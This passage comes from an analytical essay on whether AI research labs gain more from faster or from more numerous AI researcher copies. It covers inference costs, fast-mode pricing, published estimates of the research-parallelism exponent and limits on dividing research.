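Ten ordinary researchers would still take 200 days to finish this chain, so the exponent on their number is zero in this case. Adding researchers is therefore not the better choice here, even though 0.26 is lower than the λ of 0.5 used in these examples. The two figures can't be compared directly because 0.26 is for the speed of researchers and 0.5 is for their number in a different kind of work.

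Slow experiments weaken the argument from taking turns far less, provided that both sides have the same equipment. Suppose ten independent ideas each need one day of thought and a ten-day test. Ten researchers with ten test benches finish in eleven days. So does one researcher who is ten times as fast and has ten benches, because she has started all the tests by the end of the first day. With only one bench, she would need more than a hundred days, but so would ten researchers sharing one bench.

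In the past, additional researchers have often come with additional laboratories. An estimate of λ from historical data may therefore include some of the effect of the added equipment, and comparing it with a speed-up that adds no equipment would be unfair.

Yudkowsky proposes a rough test of whether thought or equipment holds a field back, which is whether its laboratories close at night. If they do, he argues, the researchers must be the limit, because anyone who could work without sleep would speed up the work. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, and he imagines that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be stuck waiting for telescope time. Theoretical mathematicians have almost nothing to wait for. If the backlog of experiments that one of Forethought's interviewees described is typical, AI research is closer to astronomy than to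 mathematics by this test.

The test shows only what limits a field at the speed researchers think today. A laboratory that uses its equipment eight hours a day could at most triple that use, by running it 24 hours a day. Researchers who were ten times as fast would soon reach that limit, even in a field where equipment now sits idle every night.

A laboratory's reliance on outside ideas is a separate problem, and Shulman's remark about Intel applies to any laboratory that works much faster than the rest of the world. Suppose a laboratory owes half its progress to its own work and half to what it learns from others. If its staff become ten times as fast and the two halves are independent, total progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If each step in its own work needs a new result from outside, the laboratory can go no faster than the outside world. It could try to produce those results itself,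 but it would then have to do the work of a much larger community.

Faster thinking also doesn't shorten communication delays, because signals can't travel faster than light. Hanson calculates that ems who think a thousand times as fast as humans need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Bostrom notes that for minds a million times as fast, sending a signal around the world would seem to take as long as a human traveller's flight. He expects fast colleagues to move into computers in the same building. This would help them talk to each other, but not to anyone outside.

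Faster thought might shorten one delay that looks fixed, the wait for a new generation of scientists. Yudkowsky quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a generation grows up that is used to it. Adding scientists doesn't make the old ones retire sooner. But in Hanson's account, ems become set in their ways after a few centuries of their own experience and have to give way to younger ones. An em running at a thousand times human speed would reach that point in a few months.

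## How AI systems trade speed against the number of copies

Speeding up today's AI systems means giving up more copies than it would with Hanson's ems, whose cost is roughly proportional to their speed. The same chips can run many slow copies of a language model or a few fast ones, but the fast ones usually produce less text in total. Past a certain speed, adding chips doesn't make a copy any faster.

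### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates one token from all the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats. Writing is therefore sequential, like a long proof, but when reading a prompt the model can process all the tokens at once because it already has them.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out what limits how fast a language model can write. For every token, the chips have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. Meta's openly released Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 chip can read about 3.3 terabytes per second, so two H100s, each holding half the model, need 21 milliseconds to read all the weights, which limits them to about 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take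 them only 0.07 milliseconds.

With a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Providers avoid this by handling many requests in a batch, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for every request. At about 300 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. Doubling the batch nearly halves the cost of a token up to that point, but larger batches make every user wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

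In practice, large batches slow each user down sooner than this. The chips keep a record of each request's text and reread it for every new token. Requests share the model's weights but not these records. With Mistral Large 2, a model of 123 billion weights, the record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 for the model itself. When a batch has about seven or more such requests, the records take longer to read than the model. This would often happen with AI researchers working through large bodies of code. Larger batches also require the chips to send each other more data.

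### Adding chips

A provider can shorten the reading time by dividing the model among more chips, but the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in each layer of the model. In Erdil's simplest formula for short texts, with the batch at its efficient size of about 300:

delay per token = 2 · E · h · (√N − 1) + M / (N · B)

N is the number of chips, M is the size of the model, and B is the speed at which each chip reads memory. E is the number of exchanges between chips per token, and h is the time a signal takes to get from one chip to the next. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges each, so E is 320, and h is about a millionth of a second. The delay per token in milliseconds is then 0.64 · (√N − 1) + 42.4/N. Adding chips increases the first term, the time signals spend travelling between chips, and reduces the second, the time spent reading memory.

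| Chips sharing the model | Tokens per second for each request | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | |
| 4 | 89 | 91% |
| 8 | 154 | 74% |
| 16 | 219 | 42% |
| 26 | 234 | 7% |

In every row, the model serves the same 300 requests. The first doubling of chips almost doubles the speed, so each token takes little extra chip time. Beyond 26 chips, communication takes more time than the faster reading saves, so adding chips slows the model down.

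This formula underestimates the cost of high speed because it leaves out the time it takes to move data between chips, which Erdil's full model includes. With one-byte weights, an efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B runs 136 requests on seven chips and generates 107 tokens per second for each request, at a cost of $0.27 per million tokens. The fastest possible arrangement uses 24 chips to run a single request at 189 tokens per second. At the paper's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this 77% increase in speed raises the cost to about $70 per million tokens, more than 250 times as much.

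### Other ways to gain speed

Shrinking the batch is one way to get closer to the maximum speed. It reduces the data that chips exchange and the records they reread. The smallest possible batch is one request, and the chips must then read the whole model for that request alone.

A smaller model is also faster. As a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast. Google's PaLM models followed this closely, with minimum delays of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. But a smaller model is usually a worse researcher, so a laboratory gains speed without losing quality only if it can train a smaller model to the same standard. Storing each weight in half as many bits cuts the delay by around 20%.

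Providers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, a technique called speculative decoding. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass, just as it reads a prompt. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the small model starts a new draft. The rejection rule gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. This gain is also limited, because at 80% acceptance even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per check.

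The largest recent gains in speed have come from specialised chips. Nvidia's chips keep most of a model in separate memory stacks, whereas the chip company Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts fast memory directly on it. This memory takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs far more to make, according to a newsletter article also titled *Cerebras*. Groq, another chip company, fits only about 230 megabytes on each chip, so Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight would need more than 600 of them. Groq's chips read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, yet in Erdil's data from 2024 Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips. Once memory is read that fast, communication between chips accounts for most of the delay.

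Ordinary hardware progress has increased the number of copies more than their speed. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25%, while halving the number of chips needed.

### Choosing a speed

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to decide how fast to run its AI researchers. Let K be the computing power it has for them, measured so that one copy at ordinary speed takes one unit, and suppose a copy at speed s takes s^κ units. The laboratory can then run n = K/s^κ copies. Progress responds to number with the exponent λ and to speed with an exponent of 1, so:

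rate of progress ∝ n^λ · s = K^λ · s^(1 − κλ)

Faster copies are a better use of the chips than more copies only when κ is below 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, so doubling a copy's speed is worthwhile if it takes less than four times the computing power.

A laboratory with enough chips for 900 ordinary copies could run 300 copies that are twice as fast if each needs three times the chips, and progress would speed up by about 15%. If each needs five times the chips, the laboratory could run only 180, and progress would slow by about 11%.

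Hanson's assumption about ems amounts to κ = 1. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes the same assumption. It supposes that a researcher fifty times as fast as a human would need about ten H100s, and that one at human speed would need a fifth of an H100. The post acknowledges that this ignores the savings from running AI systems more slowly.

For Llama 3 70B, κ rises with the model's speed. In the table above, it is about 1.1 between two chips and four, 1.3 between four and eight, 2.0 between eight and sixteen, and 7 for the last step. A laboratory should therefore speed up its copies until κ reaches 1/λ, then spend any further computing power on more copies. The simple formula gives a best speed of about 120 tokens per second if λ is 0.8, 190 if it is 0.5 and 220 if it is 0.3. People who disagree widely about λ would still choose speeds within a factor of two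 of each other, because running much faster on this hardware takes so much more computing power. Faster chips would raise all three speeds.

If experiments or people hold the work back, so that the exponent on speed is less than 1, a given speedup has to reduce the number of copies by less to be worthwhile. For example, with an exponent of 0.8 and λ at 0.5, κ would have to be below 1.6 instead of 2.

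### What providers charge for speed

Several companies now sell the same model at more than one speed, which gives a rough way to estimate κ. If a copy m times as fast costs p times as much to run for an hour, then p = m^κ, so:

κ = ln p / ln m

Providers charge by the token, and a faster copy processes more tokens per hour, so we find p by multiplying the ratio of the prices per token by m. Using the price ratio alone would make κ too low by exactly 1.

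According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a faster setting for some Claude models produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, with no change in the model's abilities. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 at the standard setting. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists up to 2.5 times the speed for $40 per million output tokens, compared with the standard rate of $20 in OpenAI's *Pricing*. A copy that runs 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token costs five times as much per hour, so κ is about 1.8. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory that moved its whole budget to the fast setting would have a fifth as many copies and make progress about 12% faster.

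OpenAI also has a faster service, Ultrafast, that runs on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 times the standard speed. For two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's *Flagship models* prices Ultrafast at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. The last two rows of the table assume that these models gain as much speed as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

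| Offer | Speed | Price per token | Cost of a copy per hour | κ | Speed pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast, at launch | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| The same with the launch discount | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Ultrafast until February 2027 | 14× | 3× | 42× | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Ultrafast from March 2027 | 14× | 6× | 84× | 1.7 | 0.60 |

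The prices in the table can differ widely from providers' costs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the first Claude fast mode cost six times the standard rate. Willison (2026) noted that a discount halved that price until 16 February. The same speed-up now costs twice the standard rate. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to provide it, but the temporary discount and the planned doubling of the Ultrafast price are not evidence about chip costs. Providers may also charge impatient customers a larger margin, or set a high price to ration scarce hardware. According to Techzine's *OpenAI ruilt met GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Nvidia in voor Cerebras*, ordinary graphics chips still supply OpenAI's most cost-effective tokens for general use. A company that runs its own models would have to calculate κ from its own chips.

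The advertised speeds are maximums, which makes κ look lower than it is. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard speed is about 54. For the ordinary fast setting, OpenAI guarantees only that Sol will exceed 80 tokens per second, about 1.5 times the standard speed. A customer who got only the guaranteed speed for twice the price per token would face a κ of 2.7, and at λ = 0.5 would do better to buy more copies at the standard speed.

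Customers also want speed for reasons that have little to do with research. Erdil found that his model best matched market data when the value of a token rose with about the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast was worth eight times as much. Under the allocation rule above, a research laboratory would value a token in proportion to s^((1−λ)/λ). That exponent is 1 at λ = 0.5 and reaches 3 only if λ is as low as 0.25. So unless researchers duplicate each other's work very heavily, a laboratory's AI researchers should probably run more slowly than the models that companies sell to the public. Anthropic similarly advises programmers to use the fast setting for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and the standard setting for long tasks that the model does alone.

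### Tokens and thought

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens per second. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists the model's speed as 54 tokens per second, and its Korean edition lists 71. The model writes about 15 to 20 times as fast as a person talks, and at 750 tokens per second it would write more than 200 times as fast.

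A language model that writes 200 times as fast as a person doesn't necessarily think 200 times as fast. A chess player may see a good move without putting it into words, while a language model may write thousands of tokens before it settles on one. A model that needed ten times as many tokens as a person needed words would lose most of a twentyfold speed advantage. It would lose more if it made mistakes that a person would have avoided and had to start again.

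Models also differ in how many tokens they need, so two systems that generate tokens equally fast can take different amounts of time to finish the same task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents at about 60% of the cost per task, mainly because Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in the index. For research, the useful measure of speed is how long a system takes to finish a task compared with a person of similar ability. The fiftyfold speed in the slow-corporations post includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the advantage during working hours is about seventeenfold.

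An AI system spends much of its working time searching files, running programs and waiting for the results, which it must read before it can write again. Anthropic's fast setting speeds up the writing but does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Suppose a system makes a hundred short requests to its tools, and each time waits 2.5 seconds and then writes 100 tokens at 50 tokens per second. It spends 250 seconds waiting and 200 writing. Writing 2.5 times as fast would cut the total from 450 seconds to 330, so the whole task would be only 1.4 times as fast. At twice the price per token, κ for the whole task would be about 3.2 instead of 1.8, and the fast setting would be worth buying only if λ were below about 0.31.

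## How much researchers working in parallel add

Whether a laboratory should pay for faster copies could therefore depend on whether λ is above or below 0.31. How faster researchers compare with additional ones also depends on λ. A tenfold speed-up is worth ten times as many researchers if λ is 1, but 100,000 times as many if λ is 0.2. A century of steady economic growth provides almost no evidence about which value is right.

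### What steady growth leaves open

From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year (g), while research effort grew by 5.15% (g_L). With these figures, the long-run formula λ · g_L = β · g gives a ratio λ/β of about 0.27, but it can't determine the two exponents separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits the record as well as a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.73.

Real growth is never perfectly steady, and its variations might help to estimate λ. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) added random fluctuations to Jones's equation and looked for the exponents that made the American data assembled by Bloom and colleagues most likely. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, and a negative value would mean that extra researchers slow progress down.

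Research effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes the exponents hard to separate. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample for separating them by 1 − ρ², which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. Estimating the equation's three unknowns (λ, β and the constant) from noisy data takes at least four observations.

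The ratio λ/β can be estimated far more precisely. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to a hundred resampled versions of the data and set aside the six in which λ was negative, the median ratio was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. That is precise enough for many long-run forecasts. Forethought, for example, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, which requires only the ratio. A laboratory could not use the ratio alone to decide whether to make its AI researchers faster or more numerous.

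Erdil and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all, because they could not statistically rule out a λ of zero. But a sample this uninformative can't rule out a λ of 1 or 2 either. The measure is also indirect. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, rather than counting researchers.

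### What a sudden change would show

If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing at 5.15% a year, the immediate jump in growth would depend only on λ, because ideas would not yet be harder to find. How quickly the extra growth then faded would also be informative. The table shows the results for three pairs of exponents that fit the American averages equally well.

| λ | β | Growth just after the doubling | Years until half the extra growth has gone |
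|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 2.82% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.99% | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.62% | 61 |

In all three cases technology ends up about 21% more advanced than it would have been, and only the path there differs.

Even an overnight doubling might not settle the question for a whole economy. The first two rows differ by about 0.8 percentage points of growth. When Jones compared American growth before 1929 with growth after 1950, his margin of error was more than twice that, even though he averaged over decades. Economists therefore look for smaller and more frequent changes in the research effort of companies, industries or countries.

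These changes can also give misleading estimates of λ, because people don't assign researchers at random. If companies hire when a field looks promising, staff and discoveries will rise together even if the new staff contribute little, and the estimate will be too high. If a government sends researchers into a field because it is stuck, the estimate will be too low. The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes how much research people do but has no other effect on how much they discover. A tax credit that one region introduces for budgetary reasons might qualify. Good instruments are hard to find, and they usually make an estimate less precise as well as less biased.

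### Published estimates

Unlike β, λ doesn't depend on the units used to measure technology. If doubling the staff makes the density of chips grow 41% faster, it also makes the number of components along a chip's edge grow 41% faster. In principle, estimates of λ from different fields can therefore be compared.

The exponent depends on whether research effort is measured by spending or by the number of researchers. If a company has to quadruple its spending to hire twice as many researchers, because it must outbid its rivals for them, the exponent on spending will be half the exponent on researchers.

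Most published estimates of the exponent on research effort are low. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates in an appendix. Three studies of American patents put the exponent between 0.12 and 0.34, and a study of the United States and Germany put it between 0.10 and 0.48. Estimates in Porter and Stern's study of patents in rich OECD countries range from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the version of the model, so estimates can vary as much with the model as with the country.

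Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, statistically combined the results of many such studies and found an average exponent of around 0.2. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15%, and that a team would have to be 32 times as large to match the original team working twice as fast.

The true figure may be higher. Sequeira and Neves averaged over studies that measured research effort in different ways, and the exponent tended to be larger in those that measured it by labour, the relevant input here. It also tended to be larger in studies that used instrumental variables, as we would expect if poor measurement had pulled the other estimates down. If half the variation in recorded research effort is error, a simple regression estimates a true exponent of 0.5 as 0.25. Patents add some error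 too, since a change in patent law can change how many patents people file without changing how much they discover. However, the exponent was smaller in samples of only rich countries, which do most of the world's research. Sequeira and Neves also found some signs of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample of all results.

### Estimates from software

Data on software should be more relevant to AI research than national patent counts are. The best data Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated constantly since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing power, counting about 99 Elo rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

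Efficiency and the number of tests did not always change together, so the two exponents can be estimated separately here. The estimates were 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08) and 0.48 for β. At that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%.

The Stockfish exponent of 0.39 is not necessarily the value of λ for software research, because the input is the number of tests rather than the number of people. Stockfish's developers might have run twice as many tests because twice as many people had ideas, or because the same people had more computers and tried ideas they would once have rejected. In the second case, the exponent is closer to describing the effect of experiment compute. The figure is most relevant to a laboratory that increases its researchers and its experiments together.

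The biggest single advance in the record came in 2020, when the program began to evaluate positions with a small neural network and its efficiency jumped. This advance also had little to do with the volume of testing. Erdil and colleagues allowed for such jumps in their model, but they had no instrumental variable to address the possibility that people ran more tests when the program was improving quickly for other reasons.

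For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they counted as researchers the people publishing papers on the subject. With so little data, they used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and uses the evidence to narrow it. Their starting range for λ ran from 0.08 to 12.7, with a median of 1.

| Field | Median estimate of λ | 90% range |
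|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

All four medians are above 1, but they are not good evidence that extra researchers help more than faster ones. A single average growth rate mainly constrains the ratio of the exponents, and the wide ranges for λ depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

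### Crowded fields

Studies of how scientists use each other's work suggest one reason λ might be low. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that fields replaced their central ideas more slowly when they published more papers. In years when a field published many papers, the same famous works remained the most cited.

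They attribute this to readers' limited attention. Someone facing many new papers falls back on the ones everybody already knows, so a new paper has trouble getting published, read or cited unless it builds on them. As a result, a good idea can't gradually win over readers in a large field.

This mechanism would apply to extra researchers but not to faster ones. Ten times as many scientists write ten times as many papers, but each can still read only as many as before. If the same scientists all worked ten times as fast, they would also write ten times as many papers a year, but each could read ten times as many, so the field would be no more crowded for them.

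The study measures turnover among famous papers, not the rate of discovery, so it doesn't provide a value for λ. A field might keep citing its classics while steadily building on them. Chu and Evans also acknowledge in the supplement that they can't rule out the passage of time as the real cause. A young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it, in which case the settled canon would cause the large number of papers rather than result from it.

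### What forecasters assume

Because the evidence is so thin, people who forecast AI progress have mostly had to choose λ by judgement. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used 0.7 in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might take over human work. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a forum post about the model, tested how much this choice matters. With Davidson's best-guess settings, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by about five years from 2040. With the most aggressive settings, the same change delayed it by two years from 2027.

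Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the 0.7 in his own estimate. He guessed that the labour working on language models, adjusted for its falling average quality, was doubling every year. Since 2^0.7 is about 1.6, he treated this as equivalent to keeping the same employees and making them 1.6 times as fast each year. The film argument makes the same conversion between numbers and speed, but in the other direction.

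Davidson replied that he now preferred 0.4, though he thought there was little evidence for choosing an exact value. He added that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three people who made the Stockfish estimate, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt found both figures hard to believe because of what they imply for a company with 1,000 researchers.

| λ | Who used or suggested it | 1,000 researchers match one who is | 1,000 researchers match 100 who are |
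|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Davidson in 2023, then Greenblatt | 126 times as fast | 5.0 times as fast |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt, after the discussion | 45 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |
| 0.4 | Davidson, in his reply | 16 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.2 | Besiroglu, according to Davidson, as a low value | 4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |

If the exponent is 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would achieve no more than one working at 16 times normal speed. Greenblatt thought it just about conceivable that the company's *best* researcher could compete with the rest at that speed, but the exponent compares people of equal ability. He found the claim in the last column much more reasonable, and thought a hundred researchers who are 2.5 times as fast might well keep up with a thousand ordinary ones.

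So he distinguished between λ at the margin, where a large organisation grows or shrinks somewhat, and λ over the whole range down to a single person. He put the marginal value at about 0.55 and thought 0.4 was also plausible. For the whole range, 0.4 was close to the lowest value he could believe.

The distinction makes sense, because the first few researchers in a field can easily stay out of each other's way. Suppose λ is 0.7 up to a hundred researchers and 0.4 from there to a thousand. A thousand researchers would then match one researcher who is 63 times as fast, the same as with a constant λ of 0.6. Someone who studied only large organisations would measure 0.4 and, if they assumed it held for smaller numbers too, would underestimate the combined output of the thousand by a factor of four.

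Greenblatt's objection relies on intuition, which is not very reliable about a person who does 16 years of work in one year. But the objection does show that we can't safely use a single exponent for every size of workforce. This matters for AI because the number of researchers might go from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and everything known about λ comes from the smaller end of that range.

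### Two meanings of λ

Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson were talking about different quantities. He meant only how much less useful it is to add people than to speed them up. Davidson's 0.4 might also have included the effect of having too few chips for experiments.

A little arithmetic shows that the two could have been describing the same laboratory. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. In a simple model, that gives computing power an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. If λ in his narrow sense is 0.7, then:

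rate of progress ∝ compute^0.4 · (n^0.7 · s)^0.6

With the chips held fixed, the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, almost exactly Davidson's figure. The exponent on speed also falls, from 1 to 0.6, so it still takes 27 times as many researchers to match a tenfold speed-up, the same as when λ is 0.7 and chips are not a constraint. Someone who mistook 0.42 for the narrow λ and left the exponent on speed at 1 would conclude that it took about 240 times as many.

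Wrongly leaving the exponent on speed at 1 could change what a laboratory buys. Faster copies are worthwhile if κ, which measures how steeply their cost rises with speed, is less than the exponent on speed divided by the exponent on number. Here that limit is 0.6/0.42, or about 1.4, so the fast settings with a κ of 1.8 would be a bad purchase. The mistake would raise the limit to about 2.4 and make them look like a good one.

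### Varying the number of AI copies

AI systems let researchers measure λ much more directly. A laboratory can give the same problem to one, ten or a hundred copies, with the number chosen at random, so the results aren't skewed by larger teams getting more promising problems. The extra copies are also exactly as able as the first. If one copy takes 100 hours to reach a certain result and ten copies take 25, progress is four times as fast, and λ over that range is about 0.6.

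It is harder to learn about λ from the most common kind of test, in which many copies try the same problem independently and the score is how often at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. One copy working ten times as fast could make ten attempts one after another in the same time and do just as well. Each additional attempt raises the score by less because the easier problems are already solved, not because the copies get in each other's way. A faster copy would be left with the same hard problems.

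Extra attempts can also be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how easy it is to recognise a good answer. If a program can check each answer, one success is enough, and ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each will include a correct answer 97% of the time. If the copies have to vote, they will choose wrongly whenever one particular mistake is more common than the correct answer.

Comparing one long chain of reasoning with many short ones, using the same total computing, comes closer to answering the question. Suppose ten copies of a model each write 10,000 tokens about a problem, and another copy writes 100,000 tokens in a single chain. At ordinary speed, the long chain takes ten times as long, but if that copy ran ten times as fast, it would finish when the other ten do. The comparison therefore shows how ten times the speed compares with ten times as many copies, for that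 problem and that model, even if no chip can yet run the model that fast.

If the long chain does better, the problem benefits from work in which each step builds on the last. If the short chains do better, the fast copy probably stuck to an early mistake, since it could have done what the ten copies did by starting afresh every 10,000 tokens. That would be a real weakness in today's models, but developers might be able to train it away, and it would be little evidence of how much research in general depends on doing steps in sequence.

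Problems with known answers also leave out much of what λ is supposed to cover, because independent attempts at a fixed problem involve duplicated work but no sharing of results. A test closer to real research would have a group of copies spend several weeks improving something like Stockfish. Every copy could use every accepted change, and each improvement would make the next one harder to find. Doubling the number of copies halfway through would separate λ from β, as doubling the number of researchers overnight would in an economy, but without waiting eight years or more for the extra growth to fade.

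To compare adding copies with speeding them up, the experimenters would also need a run in which the original copies worked twice as fast, with the same stock of chips in both runs. The measured exponents would then include the time copies spend waiting to run experiments.

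## Why research cannot be divided without limit

Even a careful measurement of λ in a group of a hundred AI copies might be a poor guide to its value for a million copies. Jones's equation applies the same exponent to a workforce of any size, which implies that technology can advance at any speed with enough researchers. In the example where technology takes 75 years to double and λ is 0.5, about sixteen trillion times as many researchers would double it in ten minutes.

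This hardly matters when the number of human researchers grows by 5% a year. But Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match top researchers, the chips of one leading AI company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, if the systems cost no more to run than today's. Such companies now employ thousands. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked the equation only against growth of a few percent a year.

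### Trammell's ceiling

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, published in July 2026, Trammell builds into the model a limit on how far research can be divided. To show why the limit is needed, he gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes. Better tools might shorten the rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at once instead of waiting their turn on the real line.

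Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. He also gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at a time. In his model, usable research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb. A simple version in Jones's notation (not Trammell's own equation) is:

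dA/dt = δ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(1−β)

Here P is the largest number of researchers who can work usefully at the same time. If P is 1,000, the equation is the same as Jones's for up to 1,000 researchers, and any researchers beyond that add nothing.

Trammell thinks technological progress has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers rather than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, L was nearly always smaller than P, and the historical record contains almost no information about P. That would make his model hard to test. It would also mean that Jones's equation could fit the past well and still fail for millions of AI copies.

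A real laboratory would probably approach the ceiling gradually. Suppose progress is instead proportional to L · P / (L + P), which is close to L when there are few researchers and can never exceed P. The measured λ would then be 0.9 when L is a ninth of P, 0.5 when L equals P, and 0.1 when L is nine times P. If a laboratory measured 0.5, ten times as many researchers would make progress 1.8 times as fast, rather than the 3.2 times it might expect if it assumed λ would stay at 0.5, and no number of researchers could more than double the rate.

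Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, avoid this problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by not assuming that the exponents are constant. Without that assumption, a measurement at one workforce size no longer gives a forecast for another.

### Three possible outcomes

After full automation, better software would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. A ceiling matters if the researchers multiply faster than the laboratory's ability to use them. Trammell describes three cases:

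1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The standard forecast then survives.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

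Some invented numbers show how much the cases can differ. Let the number of copies be proportional to the technology level, A, and let P be proportional to A^θ. At θ = 1, each doubling of the technology doubles the number of copies the laboratory can use. At θ = 0.5, it raises that number by 41%. If the laboratory starts with exactly as many copies as it can use, and θ is no greater than 1, then:

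growth rate ∝ A^(θλ − β)

The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and an initial pace that would double the technology in a year if it stayed constant.

| θ | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of technology | Years until technology has doubled ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Rises 19% | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | Rises 9% | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | None | 10 |
| 0.25 | Falls 8% | 16 |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In this notation, the second case requires θ to be above β/λ, which is 0.5 here, so that P grows faster than the effort needed to offset rising difficulty. In the last row, progress slows down even though the laboratory has more and more copies. With r below 1, progress would slow down even without a ceiling, so an explosion in Trammell's model requires the old condition on r as well as the new one.

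Nobody knows the value of θ for AI research. AI researchers could work on better ways of coordinating AI researchers, but Trammell points out that this is also a research problem, with limits on how many can work on it at once. He still expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over from people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education.

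That one-time gain might be more important than it sounds. Suppose it lets the laboratory use a thousand times as many copies as it has. Even at θ = 0.5, the number of copies would not reach P until the technology had improved a millionfold. The software might run into physical limits before then, in which case the ceiling would never matter.

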